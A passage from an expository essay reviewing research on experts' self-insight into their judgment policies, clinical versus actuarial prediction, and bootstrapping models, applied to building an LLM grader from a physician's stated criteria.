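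Even a precise question can fail if it assumes the wrong kind of policy. Someone who rejects any answer with a dangerous error, and considers completeness only if there is none, cannot express that rule by dividing 100 points among the criteria. Rakow and, in a separate commentary, González-Vallejo, Stewart, Lassiter and Weindhardt argued that a self-insight score depends on the researcher's assumptions about how the judge combines cues. In their reply, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell agreed that poor modelling can look like poor self-insight. Poor modelling is not always the explanation, though. Hoffman's Psychologist D chose the terms in which his policy was modelled, and a plain weighted sum still reproduced his ratings slightly better than that model did.

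### Picking one's own policy out of a line-up

Some of these problems disappear if judges don't have to produce numbers. In a 1989 paper and again in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992), students judged hypothetical cases and later tried to pick out their own policy from an array, with each policy shown as a set of weights. They did so well that Reilly and Doherty wrote of an "astonishing degree of insight", although the usual correlations between the students' stated and captured weights were only poor to moderate. Those correlations were higher when the cases kept the natural relations between cues, as we would expect from the objection about invented cases.

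Clare Harries, who had interviewed the Plymouth doctors, tried the method with her colleagues in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000). The 32 family doctors in the study had made their prescribing decisions ten months earlier. Each doctor saw 12 bar charts of captured weights, one their own and the others from 11 colleagues, and chose the three that seemed closest to their own policy. They then did the same with 12 charts of stated weights. The doctors' choices included their own chart 48% of the time with captured weights and 50% with stated weights, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

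So the doctors recognised what they had done about as well as what they had said. Some of Reilly and Doherty's students had remembered particular numbers, but the long delay makes it unlikely that the doctors did.

However, a success rate of 48% requires little self-knowledge. Suppose a doctor knows only that she pays a lot of attention to diabetes, and this rules out six of the 12 charts. Three guesses among the remaining six will include her own chart half the time. One correct fact about her policy would therefore match the doctors' average, but an engineer could not write a grader's instructions from that fact alone.

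Experts also can't recognize their policies until someone has captured them. An engineer with enough ratings to draw the physician's chart could put those weights into the grader without asking the physician anything. The physician's choice from the array would mainly serve to check the regression.

### Asking at the moment of judgment

Asking people about each case as they judge it is closer to how a builder collects rationales. In *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning* (2006), Lagnado and colleagues had people learn to predict an outcome from four cues and rate, on every trial, how much they had relied on each cue. They compared these ratings with weights from a "rolling" regression, fitted to a moving window of recent trials so that it could track changes in how people used the cues as they learned. Participants distinguished strong cues from weak ones fairly early in both their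 predictions and their ratings, and the ratings correlated strongly with the regression weights.

Constant questioning may make people judge more deliberately. Newell and Shanks reply that participants were equally accurate with and without the ratings. That is reassuring but not conclusive, since two different policies can be equally accurate. The participants were also beginners at a simple task, so in that respect they were closer to Slovic's students than to his stockbrokers.

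Psychologists remain divided over the wider argument. Evans, the first author of the Plymouth study, was among several who strongly disagreed with Newell and Shanks, and questioned why anyone should presume that a decision is conscious until proven otherwise. Ogilvie and Carruthers objected that an accurate report may describe knowledge the person worked out afterwards, and Shanks and Newell conceded that many tests cannot rule this out. The objection from Ogilvie and Carruthers matters less to someone building a grader than to psychologists, because the grader can use the physician's description if it predicts her ratings, whether she observed her reasoning or worked it out later.

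### Homes, films and informed observers

Nisbett and Wilson claimed that people explain their own choices no better than outsiders could. Newell and Shanks dispute the evidence from their stocking study, in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs. The shoppers looked at the pairs from left to right, and they may have preferred each new pair unless it was worse than the one before. Because the pairs were identical, that rule always led to the last one. A shopper following it was comparing quality, as she said, and position mattered only because it set the order of comparison. No shopper could have correctly cited a difference between identical stockings, whereas an expert comparing two real answers usually has a real difference to report.

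The best recent test of the claim is by Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, with nine attributes listed for each option. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts, such as choosing based on a single attribute. Morris and colleagues fitted several models to each person's choices and found that only 40% of participants added up weighted attributes, as earlier researchers had assumed everyone did.

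The average correlation between a person's stated and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. The errors in the weights themselves were not large either. On a scale from −1 to 1, stated weights differed from fitted ones by about 0.13 on average for homes and 0.21 for films.

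In further studies, observers saw all of one participant's choices and tried to infer that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. The participants were more accurate about their own weights even though they received no bonus, with an average correlation 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes and 0.25 higher for films. Observers who resembled the participant demographically were no more accurate than others, which makes it less likely that participants were simply applying theories common among people like themselves. These results contradict Nisbett and Wilson's strongest claim, though observers were still fairly accurate from the choices alone.

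Morris and colleagues also described the home study to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their mean prediction was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. The field had evidently underestimated how much self-insight people can have under good conditions.

The conditions also favored accurate self-reports. The attributes appeared in a table, already named and separated, while a physician reading a chatbot's answer has to find them in the prose. Participants chose according to their own tastes, which differs from judging whether medical advice is safe. Their accuracy varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured reliably predicted who would be accurate. Those characteristics included how insightful people thought they were, so an engineer can't identify the self-aware experts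 by asking them.

In contrast, a student thesis by Farber (2026) found that among 471 people choosing between foods with nine attributes, only 12.9% named as most important the attribute that mattered most in their choices. Guessing would give about 11%. But each person made only 27 choices, or three per attribute, which is fewer than even the rule of thumb of five cases per cue, so the estimates of what mattered most may have been poor.

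### What 1,396 people rewarded in chatbot answers

The test closest to an LLM grader's work is *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, October 2026), which analysed PRISM, a public collection of chatbot conversations from late 2023. The raters were 1,396 crowdworkers, not experts. They first rated, from 0 to 100, how important seven attributes of an AI's answers were to them, including factuality, safety, creativity and helpfulness. Each then held about six conversations. In each conversation, up to four LLMs answered the opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. In all, they rated 29,347 answers from 21 LLMs.

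If people know what they value, someone who gives factuality high priority should give more points for it than someone who does not. To test this, Chen and colleagues measured seven attributes of each answer, including factuality, in three ways. The table shows the three measures of factuality and the average alignment over all seven attributes. Alignment is the number of extra rating points that went with an attribute when a participant's relative priority for it was one standard deviation higher.

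| Measure | How it represents "factual and informative" | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 |
| Composite | Twelve text features, weighted by how well they predict perceived factuality | 0.33 |
| Perceived profile | Other participants' average factuality rating for the LLM that wrote the answer | 0.85 |

The text proxies were poor measures of what people perceived, so on their own they would have made the study look like another failure of self-insight. The count of numbers and capitalised words was almost unrelated to whether participants found an answer factual, whereas longer answers did seem more factual to them. When the researchers used other people's perceptions to measure the attributes instead, participants' stated priorities agreed with their ratings. The agreement vanished when the researchers matched each priority with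 the profile of a different attribute, so participants were not just favouring LLMs that everyone liked.

The agreement is real but modest. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals received 5.56 more points on average, many times the effect of a stated priority. The perceived profiles describe whole LLMs rather than single answers, so they show that people who valued creativity gave higher ratings to LLMs that others found creative, but not that they gave the more creative answer a higher rating each time. The profiles are also less noisy than the other measures because they average many people's opinions, which may explain part of their advantage.

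The result suggests that some of a grader's errors come from how the LLM reads the expert's words rather than from the words themselves. A physician may be right that she rewards completeness, but the grader will still misjudge responses if it disagrees with her about which ones are complete.

Participants revealed more about how they weighed length when they commented on it directly. The survey had not asked about length, but some people complained in their comments that answers were too long or too short. Those who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave less weight to length in their other conversations, even when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities among the seven attributes did not predict how much weight they gave to length. The engineer might therefore learn more by asking the physician whether a 600-word answer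 is too long than by asking how much she values concision.

Participants also rated their reasons for choosing the best answer. These ratings closely matched how well they thought the answer had done on each attribute, and had little to do with its measurable features. The match is only limited encouragement for builders who collect rationales, because participants gave their reasons and perceptions together, in similar wording, after the conversation had ended, and could have adjusted one to fit the other.

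None of this helped much in predicting what people would prefer next. A model that ignored individual differences ordered 65.8% of pairs of new answers correctly. Adding people's stated priorities produced no detectable improvement, and adding their comments raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Individual captured weights also did no better, because six conversations were too few to estimate them. Weights from one half of a person's conversations correlated at only 0.02 with weights from the other half, while their stated reasons correlated at 0.55 or more. A test of one person's self-insight that used such weights would have compared the self-description with a far less stable measure.

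### What experts can put into words

A grader needs a usable statement from an expert, and the evidence is less favourable on stating a policy than on recognising one. Reilly and Doherty also used their students' weights to predict judgments they had held back from the analysis. In almost every case, the weights captured by regression predicted better than the weights the students stated, even though the students could pick out their own policies from an array.

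Harries's doctoral thesis, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (1995), tested and rejected two of the main explanations for general practitioners' apparent lack of self-insight: that they had self-insight they couldn't express, and that their apparent errors came from forcing their judgments into a linear model. The doctors' stated weights resembled the information they chose to look at more than the information that affected their decisions. Harries and her colleagues found the same in a second study of 30 doctors, published with the recognition test. If that holds for other experts, an engineer can rely on an expert's account to decide what a grader should look for, but not how much weight to give each item.

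The best result for experts' descriptions of their own judgment comes from flight instructors. Newell and Shanks describe a study by Ikomi and Guion (2000), who drew out each instructor's policy in a structured interview instead of asking for points. For 12 of the 19 instructors, the policy from the interview predicted their judgments more accurately than the weights captured by regression. If the two methods were equally good, we would expect nine or ten, so the interviews were not clearly better. But even matching the regression is far better than Reilly and Doherty's students managed, and the regression had the advantage of being fitted to the instructors' actual judgments, while the interviews relied only on their explanations.

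## The case that a consistent model corrects the expert

The flight instructors' interviews did well because they predicted the instructors' judgments, and most studies of self-insight use the same test for experts' descriptions of their reasoning. But experts make mistakes. If a physician rates the same answer 7 on Monday and 4 on Friday, at least one rating is wrong, and a grader that reproduced both would copy her mistake.

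People who think a grader can correct an expert argue that she has a reasonable policy but applies it inconsistently because she gets tired, bored or distracted. A formula that contains only her policy applies it the same way every time, so it can be more accurate than she is.

The evidence concerns two kinds of formula. To build an actuarial formula, researchers look at the outcomes of past patients, find which cues predicted recovery, and weight the cues accordingly. To build a bootstrapping model, they fit a regression to a human judge's judgments, as in policy capturing, and then use the regression's predictions in place of the judge's. (This is unrelated to the statistical resampling method also called bootstrapping.) Only the actuarial formula requires known outcomes. Research on actuarial formulas is older, and bootstrapping grew out of it.

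### Clinical against actuarial prediction

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared people's predictions with those made by formula. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reports that Meehl concluded the formulas led to better decisions. He also said that, for a fair comparison, the person and the formula should use exactly the same information, and researchers should not test a formula on the cases they used to build it unless they have so many cases that it makes no difference.

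*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) puts the number of studies at close to 140, with only about half a dozen favouring the human even weakly. One of its examples is parole in Pennsylvania. Interviewers rated prisoners on their prospects and on the risk that they would commit further crimes, and the parole board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. About a quarter of those released failed on parole within a year. None of the interviewers' ratings correlated above 0.06 with any of the outcomes. A formula reached a correlation of 0.22 using three cues from files that the interviewers could read: the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of prison rules broken in the past year.

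Neither number is impressive, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to the interviewers. Researchers could follow only the prisoners whom the board released, so if the interviewers were good at spotting the worst risks, those prisoners were missing from the data. Dawes and colleagues reply to this objection that critics have to find a new excuse for every study when a single explanation accounts for all of them.

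Most of the exceptions come from medicine. In one, APACHE-II, a scoring system for intensive care, predicted outcomes less accurately than a doctor. But the doctor had examined the patients, taken their histories and looked at their X-rays, so the comparison broke Meehl's first rule. A later version, APACHE-III, did better than doctors at predicting which patients would survive. Dawes and colleagues found no study in which the human predicted better than the formula when given the same information or less.

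Later reviews found a smaller advantage for formulas than this lopsided count might suggest. Grove, Zald and colleagues found formulas about 10% more accurate on average in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 review of studies on human health and behaviour. Formulas were substantially better in fewer than half of the studies (33% to 47%, depending on the analysis). Kaufmann and Wittmann report that Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached similar conclusions in a 2006 review of counselling.

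The difference is larger in hiring. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues combined 25 samples from 17 studies. Experts' overall impressions of job applicants had an average correlation of 0.28 with later job performance, while formulas using the same information reached 0.44. For university grades, the averages were 0.48 for experts and 0.58 for formulas, and for promotion at work they were 0.36 and 0.42. When Kuncel and colleagues made the strictest allowance for formulas that fit their original sample too closely, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes. In one small study of 38 students, the experts did much better than the formula, with a correlation of 0.74 for faculty ratings and 0.54 for the formula.

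Kuncel and colleagues argue that people are good at gathering information but poor at combining it, a distinction that matters for graders. Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease is a clear case of experts seeing the relevant features but combining them badly. Pathologists' judgments of severity failed to predict survival, but a formula that combined their ratings of nine separate features on each slide predicted it modestly well.

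Giving the expert the formula's answer and letting her adjust it doesn't seem to help. Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guessed which candidate had won a baseball award. The researchers correctly told them that a simple rule based on the teams' standings would be right 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups would have done better by always following the rule. Researchers have tested this in only a few settings, but the results are a reason for caution for any company that plans to have experts overrule a grader case by case.

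### When a model beats the person it copies

An actuarial formula can predict better than an expert because it is fitted to outcomes she never saw. A bootstrapping model lacks this advantage because it is fitted only to her own judgments. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, worked out when it should still predict better than she does.

The derivation starts from the lens model equation, which gives the judge's accuracy:

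ra = G · Re · Rs + C · √(1 − Re²) · √(1 − Rs²)

Now put the model in the judge's place. The model always follows its own policy, so Rs becomes 1. The first term loses its factor Rs, and the second term vanishes because √(1 − 1²) is zero. The model's accuracy, rm, is therefore

rm = G · Re

Subtracting the judge's accuracy from the model's gives the model's advantage:

Δ = G · Re · (1 − Rs) − C · √(1 − Re²) · √(1 − Rs²)

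The first part is what the model gains by being consistent, and the second is what it loses by dropping any valid knowledge that a weighted sum of the listed cues can't express. The model outperforms the expert when the gain is larger than the loss.

In the physician example, G is 0.92, Re is 0.7, Rs is 0.9 and C is 0.1. The physician's model gains 0.92 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.064 from consistency and loses 0.1 × 0.71 × 0.44 = 0.031 because it leaves out the drug interactions she sometimes notices. Its accuracy is 0.64, compared with her 0.61. If she were better at spotting things the three cues don't cover, so that C was above about 0.21, she would be more accurate than her model.

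Two extreme cases show how the condition works. If the judge already follows her policy perfectly, both parts are zero and the model predicts exactly as well as she does. If a weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome perfectly, the judge can't know anything useful that the cues leave out, so a model of any judge who has some skill but is inconsistent must predict better than she does. Real cases fall between these extremes, so we need data to tell whether the model beats the judge.

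### Twenty-nine clinicians and 861 patients

To answer this question, Goldberg reanalysed data that Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. Roughly half had been diagnosed as psychotic and the rest as neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw each patient's scores on 11 scales of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long personality questionnaire, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic. Meehl had chosen the task because clinicians believed that the two groups differed in their overall pattern of scores. If they were right, a weighted sum of the separate scores should have been a poor substitute for a clinician.

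Goldberg fitted a regression to each clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses, and then checked both the clinician and the model against the diagnoses. He did the same for the average of all 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient.

| | Typical clinician | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching (G) | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Predictability (Re) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Consistency (Rs) | 0.77 | 0.89 |
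| Knowledge outside the model (C) | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy of the ratings (ra) | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy of the model (rm) | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The typical clinician's model gained about 0.07 from consistency and lost about 0.045, which left it 0.03 ahead of the clinician. The improvement was small, but 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the clinicians they came from, and no clinician beat his or her model by a sizable margin.

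Modelling did not improve on the panel's average because averaging had already removed most of the random error. One clinician's careless rating of a patient is unlikely to be repeated by the other 28, so such errors largely cancel out. Consistency therefore rose from 0.77 to 0.89, which left a model only about 0.04 in accuracy to gain. Averaging also made the clinicians' knowledge outside the model easier to detect. If several of them recognised a telling pattern of scores, the average kept what they had in common and lost the noise around it, so C rose from 0.08 to 0.13. A model of the average discards that knowledge, which lowers accuracy by about 0.05. This loss slightly exceeded the gain from consistency, so the model was slightly less accurate than the panel.

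The panel's average was also better than the typical individual model (0.35 compared with 0.31). When a company can afford it, asking many experts about every case may remove noise better than modelling one of them. Usually it can't, which is why it wants a grader. Goldberg thought a model might still improve on the average of just a few judges, and panels of two or three are common in work on LLM graders.

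Results varied widely between hospitals, which the overall figures don't show. In one sample of 181 patients, the typical clinician was more accurate than the model (0.20 against 0.13). The clinicians' weights suited these patients badly (G was only 0.24), but C was 0.19, the highest in any sample. About half of their accuracy came from something the model had left out. In the smallest sample, of 42 patients, C was −0.16. What the clinicians added to their usual policy there made them less accurate, and the model was more accurate than they were by 0.10.

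Testing a model on the same ratings used to build it could give it an unfair advantage, so Goldberg also built models from some of the patients and tested them on the rest. When he used half of the patients to build the models, the model was still more accurate than the clinician in 86% of comparisons. When he used a tenth, or about 86 patients, the figure was 72%. In the hospital sample where the clinicians were most accurate, it was 62% for models built from 33 patients, even though each model had 11 weights to estimate. A few hundred of the physician's ratings would therefore be enough for an engineer to try this, provided that somebody had first turned each answer into a short list of numbers.

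The engineer would find it harder to decide which expert to model. The accuracy of the 29 models ranged from 0.16 to 0.43, a spread far larger than the 0.03 that modelling typically added. Goldberg found no reliable way to identify the best judge without knowing the outcomes. The most consistent clinicians were no more accurate than the others. Models of clinicians who agreed closely with the panel were about as good as the panel, while models of the dissenters were either much better or much worse. He suggested the cautious option of modelling either the panel's average or the clinician closest to it.

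### How much models gain in other tasks

Colin Camerer reviewed the evidence on bootstrapping in 1981 and concluded that it works across many kinds of judgment. According to Kaufmann and Wittmann, he included laboratory tasks, which may not resemble professional work. They also cite Armstrong's 2001 review of 11 tasks from psychology, education, finance, marketing and personnel work. Bootstrapping was more accurate than the judges in eight, equally accurate in two and less accurate in one.

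Karelaia and Hogarth found a larger average advantage for models than Goldberg had. Across their 259 tasks, judges' average accuracy was 0.55 and that of their models was 0.64. They calculated the models' figure as G × Re, without testing the models on new cases, so it is probably a little too high. Goldberg's results suggest that the error is small if the models had enough cases to learn from, since his average gain fell only from 0.03 to 0.02 when he built models from a tenth of the patients.

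They also found, as Camerer did, that models have a larger advantage when the outcome is more predictable from the cues and when the judges are less consistent. Both results follow directly from Goldberg's equation. The advantage was also larger when judges had less expertise, when they had no chance to learn the task during the study, when researchers gave them the values of the cues, and when the cues overlapped less. They found some evidence of a larger advantage in laboratories than in real settings.

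Nearly all of these conditions differ from the case that matters for a grader, in which a senior expert assesses real material. Putting Karelaia and Hogarth's averages into Goldberg's equation gives a rough check. For novices, G was 0.83, Re 0.81, Rs 0.79 and C 0.03, which gives the model an advantage of about 0.13. For experts, the values were 0.68, 0.74, 0.83 and 0.17, which reduces the advantage to about 0.02.

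Kaufmann and Wittmann got results close to this estimate. They left out studies in which judges received feedback, because people in real jobs seldom get any. They compared 1,110 models with their judges on 52 tasks. Models were more accurate in 42 of the tasks, by 0.07 on average. The table shows the average gain in accuracy from replacing judges with their models, before correction for measurement error.

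| Field | All judges | Experts only |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Business | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Education | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Psychology | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Other, such as weather and sport | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| All fields | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Experts' models gained between 0.00 and 0.04 in every field. The large apparent differences between fields come mostly from students. In psychology, nearly the whole average comes from one study, in which eight students tried to predict other people's scores on an attitude scale and an exam. Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that the gain depends on the field or on expertise, and for experts the margin of error runs from −0.07 to 0.10.

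Results for individual tasks vary more than the averages do. When students estimated runners' marathon times, models of the students did better than the students themselves by 0.16 to 0.24. When clinicians estimated people's intelligence from their responses to inkblots, the models did worse than the clinicians by 0.14 to 0.17. Models of four weather forecasters were no better than the forecasters at predicting either temperature or rain. Karelaia and Hogarth cite the same forecasters as an example of remarkably accurate judgment.

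Kaufmann and Wittmann also corrected the components of the lens model for measurement error and other statistical distortions, in a slightly smaller set of 44 tasks. The average gain rose to 0.23. In medicine it rose from about zero to 0.35, the largest gain of any field, and experts now seemed to gain more than novices (0.22 versus 0.17). They regard the corrected figures as more accurate, but the medical result depends heavily on the correction, and the corrected figures estimate how models would perform if there were no measurement error. Someone who replaced a doctor with a model would have to use the measurements that exist, so the uncorrected figures are a better guide to what that person would see.

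### What a weighted sum leaves out

The size of the model's advantage depends heavily on C, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it. Dawes and colleagues divide a judgment into three parts: random error, a part that a weighted sum of the cues can predict, and a stable remainder that might reflect intuition or a sense of the whole pattern. They report that only the second part is consistently related to outcomes, which would mean that a model loses nothing useful by leaving out the other two.

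That is too strong as a general rule. C was above zero for Goldberg's typical clinician, and Karelaia and Hogarth's average for experts was 0.17. A low average is also weak evidence about tasks in which the judge has much more information than the researcher recorded.

The clearest evidence comes from comparing tasks by how judges obtained their cues. In some of Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks, researchers gave judges a value for every cue, while in others judges had to work out the values themselves and often had to decide what to look for. C averaged 0.03 when researchers supplied the cues and 0.13 when judges had to find them. Karelaia and Hogarth attribute the difference to judges who look for themselves also using information that the researchers left out of the model.

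Suppose the engineer gave the physician only three numbers for each answer, one each for completeness, urgency and length. She couldn't notice a dangerous drug interaction from those numbers, and a model with the same numbers would lose very little. If she reads the answer itself, she may notice the interaction, an outdated dose, or a tone that would frighten a patient into doing nothing. Any of these could affect both her rating and what the patient does next. None of them is in the model, so their effects all end up in C.

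In tasks with more than three cues, judges who had to find the cues were less consistent than judges who were given them (Rs of 0.75 compared with 0.83), but they were more accurate (0.62 compared with 0.46) and their weights were closer to the right ones (G of 0.80 compared with 0.67). The two groups had different tasks and different judges, so finding the cues may not be why the first group did better. Still, the comparison shows why inconsistency alone is a poor reason to replace an expert, since some of what looks like noise in a regression may be a response to something real.

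Experts who rate a chatbot's answers always have to find the cues themselves, so a regression on a few listed features would be weakest here. An LLM grader reads the whole answer, as a physician does, and could in principle also detect a drug interaction. Whether it does depends on its instructions and training. Goldberg's equation can't settle this, because it assumes a model that uses only the listed cues and applies them with perfect consistency, and an LLM might not do either.

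### Steady errors survive

A bootstrapping model removes only the errors that vary from one judgment to the next. If the physician always rewards length, her model will too. In Goldberg's equation, the model has the same G as the judge, so its accuracy can't exceed G × Re.

Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser made this point in 1965, five years before Goldberg's paper. Joe Ward, of the Air Force laboratory where policy capturing got its name, and his colleague Davis had suggested that a computer could learn to assign people to jobs from the decisions of officials who already did so. As Goldberg reports, Cronbach and Gleser agreed that this would remove fluctuations in an official's standards and attention and, if the computer learned from several officials, their individual quirks. But if the officials shared a misconception about some piece of information, the computer would learn that too.

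In Goldberg's data, replacing a typical clinician with a model of that clinician raised accuracy from 0.28 to 0.31. A simple actuarial formula that added three MMPI scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44. Most of the clinicians' shortfall came from using the wrong weights, which consistency could not correct.

The same is true of a committee that chose graduate students at the University of Oregon. Kuncel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.19 between the committee's average rating and the students' later success. Kaufmann and Wittmann put the gain from modelling the committee at 0.06. A formula fitted to the students' later success reached a correlation of 0.40, although it used less information than the committee had seen.

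In the extreme case, a model of the overall judgments of Einhorn's pathologists predicted survival no better than the pathologists did. Applying a policy more consistently can't make it useful if it is unrelated to the outcome.

This limit is hard to see for a company with no outcomes to check. A grader that shares the physician's steady preference for long answers will agree with her very well, and better than she agrees with herself if her own ratings are noisy enough. The company couldn't tell from those agreement rates that the preference is a mistake. The grader would also apply it to a hundred thousand answers, whereas a human panel would have included some people who disagreed.

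### Models of verdicts, not of explanations

Researchers built every bootstrapping model in these reviews from the judges' judgments, not by asking the judges for their weights. A grader based on a physician's explanation is therefore a different kind of model, even if it applies her explanation with perfect consistency.

In 1961, when the idea was new, Yntema and Torgerson imagined that people and computers could cooperate better if "a man could tell the computers how he wanted decisions made". An engineer who pastes an expert's account into a prompt is doing something close to that. But their experiment, as Goldberg describes it, took the policy from a person's judgments rather than from the person's account of it. People learned by practice to judge 180 combinations of size, shape and colour, under a rule in which the effect of one feature depended on the others. By the end, one person's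 judgments had a correlation of 0.84 with the right answers. A weighted sum fitted to those judgments reached 0.89, even though the true rule was not a weighted sum.

The physician example shows how a policy taken from the expert's words can fail. She said that completeness deserved 60 points, urgency 30 and length 10. A formula that follows these weights exactly has a G of 0.72, because the outcome depends mostly on urgency and falls as length increases. With Re at 0.7, its accuracy is 0.72 × 0.7 = 0.50, compared with 0.61 for the physician and 0.64 for the model fitted to her ratings. The formula is less accurate than the physician because it loses more from her mistaken account of her weights than it gains from being consistent.

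A better account would change the result. To equal the physician's 0.61, a perfectly consistent formula needs a G of about 0.87, somewhat less than the 0.92 of her real policy. A formula built from her stated reasoning can therefore contain some error and still match her, and the less consistent she is, the more error it can contain. The flight instructors' interviews predicted their judgments about as well as regressions did, which suggests that some experts could describe their own reasoning accurately enough.

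Kuncel and colleagues are more optimistic. When there are too few cases to estimate weights, they recommend letting experts set them, preferably several experts together, and they say that a formula with an expert's subjective weights would still beat the expert. Their data compare experts with formulas but don't test that claim separately. Dawes gives it some support in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, where he argues that formulas can predict well even with weights that are far from ideal. Whether a grader built from an expert's words can correct the expert therefore depends on how wrong the stated weights can be before the verdicts change.

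## How far wrong weights change the verdicts

An expert can be quite wrong about her weights and still describe a formula that ranks answers much as she does. When one answer is better than another on nearly every cue, any sensible set of weights ranks it higher. The weights decide the order only when the cues disagree, so how much wrong weights change the ranking depends on how often that happens.

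We can calculate the damage. Let w be the stated weights and v the captured weights, both applied to the same standardized cues, and let R be the table of correlations between the cues. The two sets of scores then correlate at

r = w′Rv / √(w′Rw · v′Rv)

The numerator multiplies each stated weight by each captured weight and by the correlation between their cues, then adds the products. The denominator does the same for each set of weights paired with itself, which keeps r between −1 and 1. If the cues are uncorrelated, r is the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights.

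Suppose an expert states weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for four cues, but the weights inferred from her judgments are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. She underrates her main cue and claims to use one that she ignores. If the cues are uncorrelated, the numerator is 0.28 + 0.06 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.36 and the denominator is √(0.30 × 0.54) = 0.402, so r is about 0.89. If every pair of cues correlates at 0.5, r rises to 0.68 / √(0.65 × 0.77) = 0.96, because a case that is strong on one cue tends to be strong on the others.

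For a grader that compares answers, the more useful measure is the share of pairs that the two sets of weights rank in opposite order. If the scores are normally distributed, that share is arccos(r)/π, where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. The table gives the share for the expert's stated weights and for a formula that weights all four cues equally.

| Compared with her captured weights | Unrelated cues | All correlations 0.5 |
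|---|---|---|
| Stated weights | r = 0.89, 15% of pairs reversed | r = 0.96, 9% reversed |
| Equal weights | r = 0.68, 26% reversed | r = 0.90, 14% reversed |

Every number the imaginary physician gave was wrong, but her account is still much better than none. For comparison, her own ratings in March and April correlated at 0.81, which means she would reverse about 20% of pairs herself. However, she would reverse different pairs each time, while a grader with the wrong weights always errs on the same kind of pair.

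### Random and equal weights

Robyn Dawes once argued that bootstrapping models succeed because they extract the valid principles a judge follows poorly. A year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) wrote, "I was wrong." He had asked a research assistant to replace the judges' captured weights with random ones. They standardized the cues and oriented each so that a higher value pointed to a higher outcome. For each task, they then made 10,000 formulas, drawing a random number for each cue and using its absolute value as the weight.

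The table shows results that Dawes and Corrigan published in 1974 and Dawes later reprinted. Each figure is a correlation with the true outcome. The last column is for weights that the researchers fitted to outcomes and tested on new cases.

| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
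| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights were on average at least as accurate as the judges in every task, and more accurate than the models of the judges in three of the five. Equal weights were more accurate than both the judges and the models in all five. They must also be more accurate than random formulas are on average, because averaging thousands of random formulas produces equal weights, and a panel's average is more accurate than its typical member.

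This result means that a model can predict better than the expert it copies without having captured her expertise. The model is consistent and she is not, so any consistent formula might have done as well. Comparing the model with one that uses random weights removes that difference, since both are perfectly consistent. If the random weights do equally well, the expert's weights added nothing useful beyond the direction of each cue. An engineer whose grader predicts outcomes better than the physician therefore can't conclude that her explanation captured her judgment. He can test this by running the same criteria with equal weights and seeing whether the grader gets worse.

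The random formulas still depended on human knowledge, because someone had to choose the cues and know whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes thought expertise lay in this knowledge. If so, an expert's account could help a grader even if all its weights were useless.

Weights did matter for the psychiatric patients in the table, where fitted weights reached 0.46 and equal weights only 0.34. Fitted weights did worse than equal ones for the students' grades, but the researchers had only 90 students for ten cues, or nine per cue. Dawes cites simulations in which fitted weights needed 15 or 20 cases per cue before they predicted new cases better than equal weights.

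Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the test on 847 candidates for management jobs, in three samples from two companies. Psychologists with doctorates rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then gave an overall rating. Random weights on the seven ratings, the same for every candidate in a run, predicted supervisors' later ratings of the candidates' work with average correlations of 0.18, 0.34 and 0.24 in the three samples. The correlations for the psychologists' overall ratings were 0.17, 0.16 and 0.13. The random weights predicted the supervisors' ratings better than the psychologists did in 77% of 10,000 runs in the first sample and in every run in the other two.

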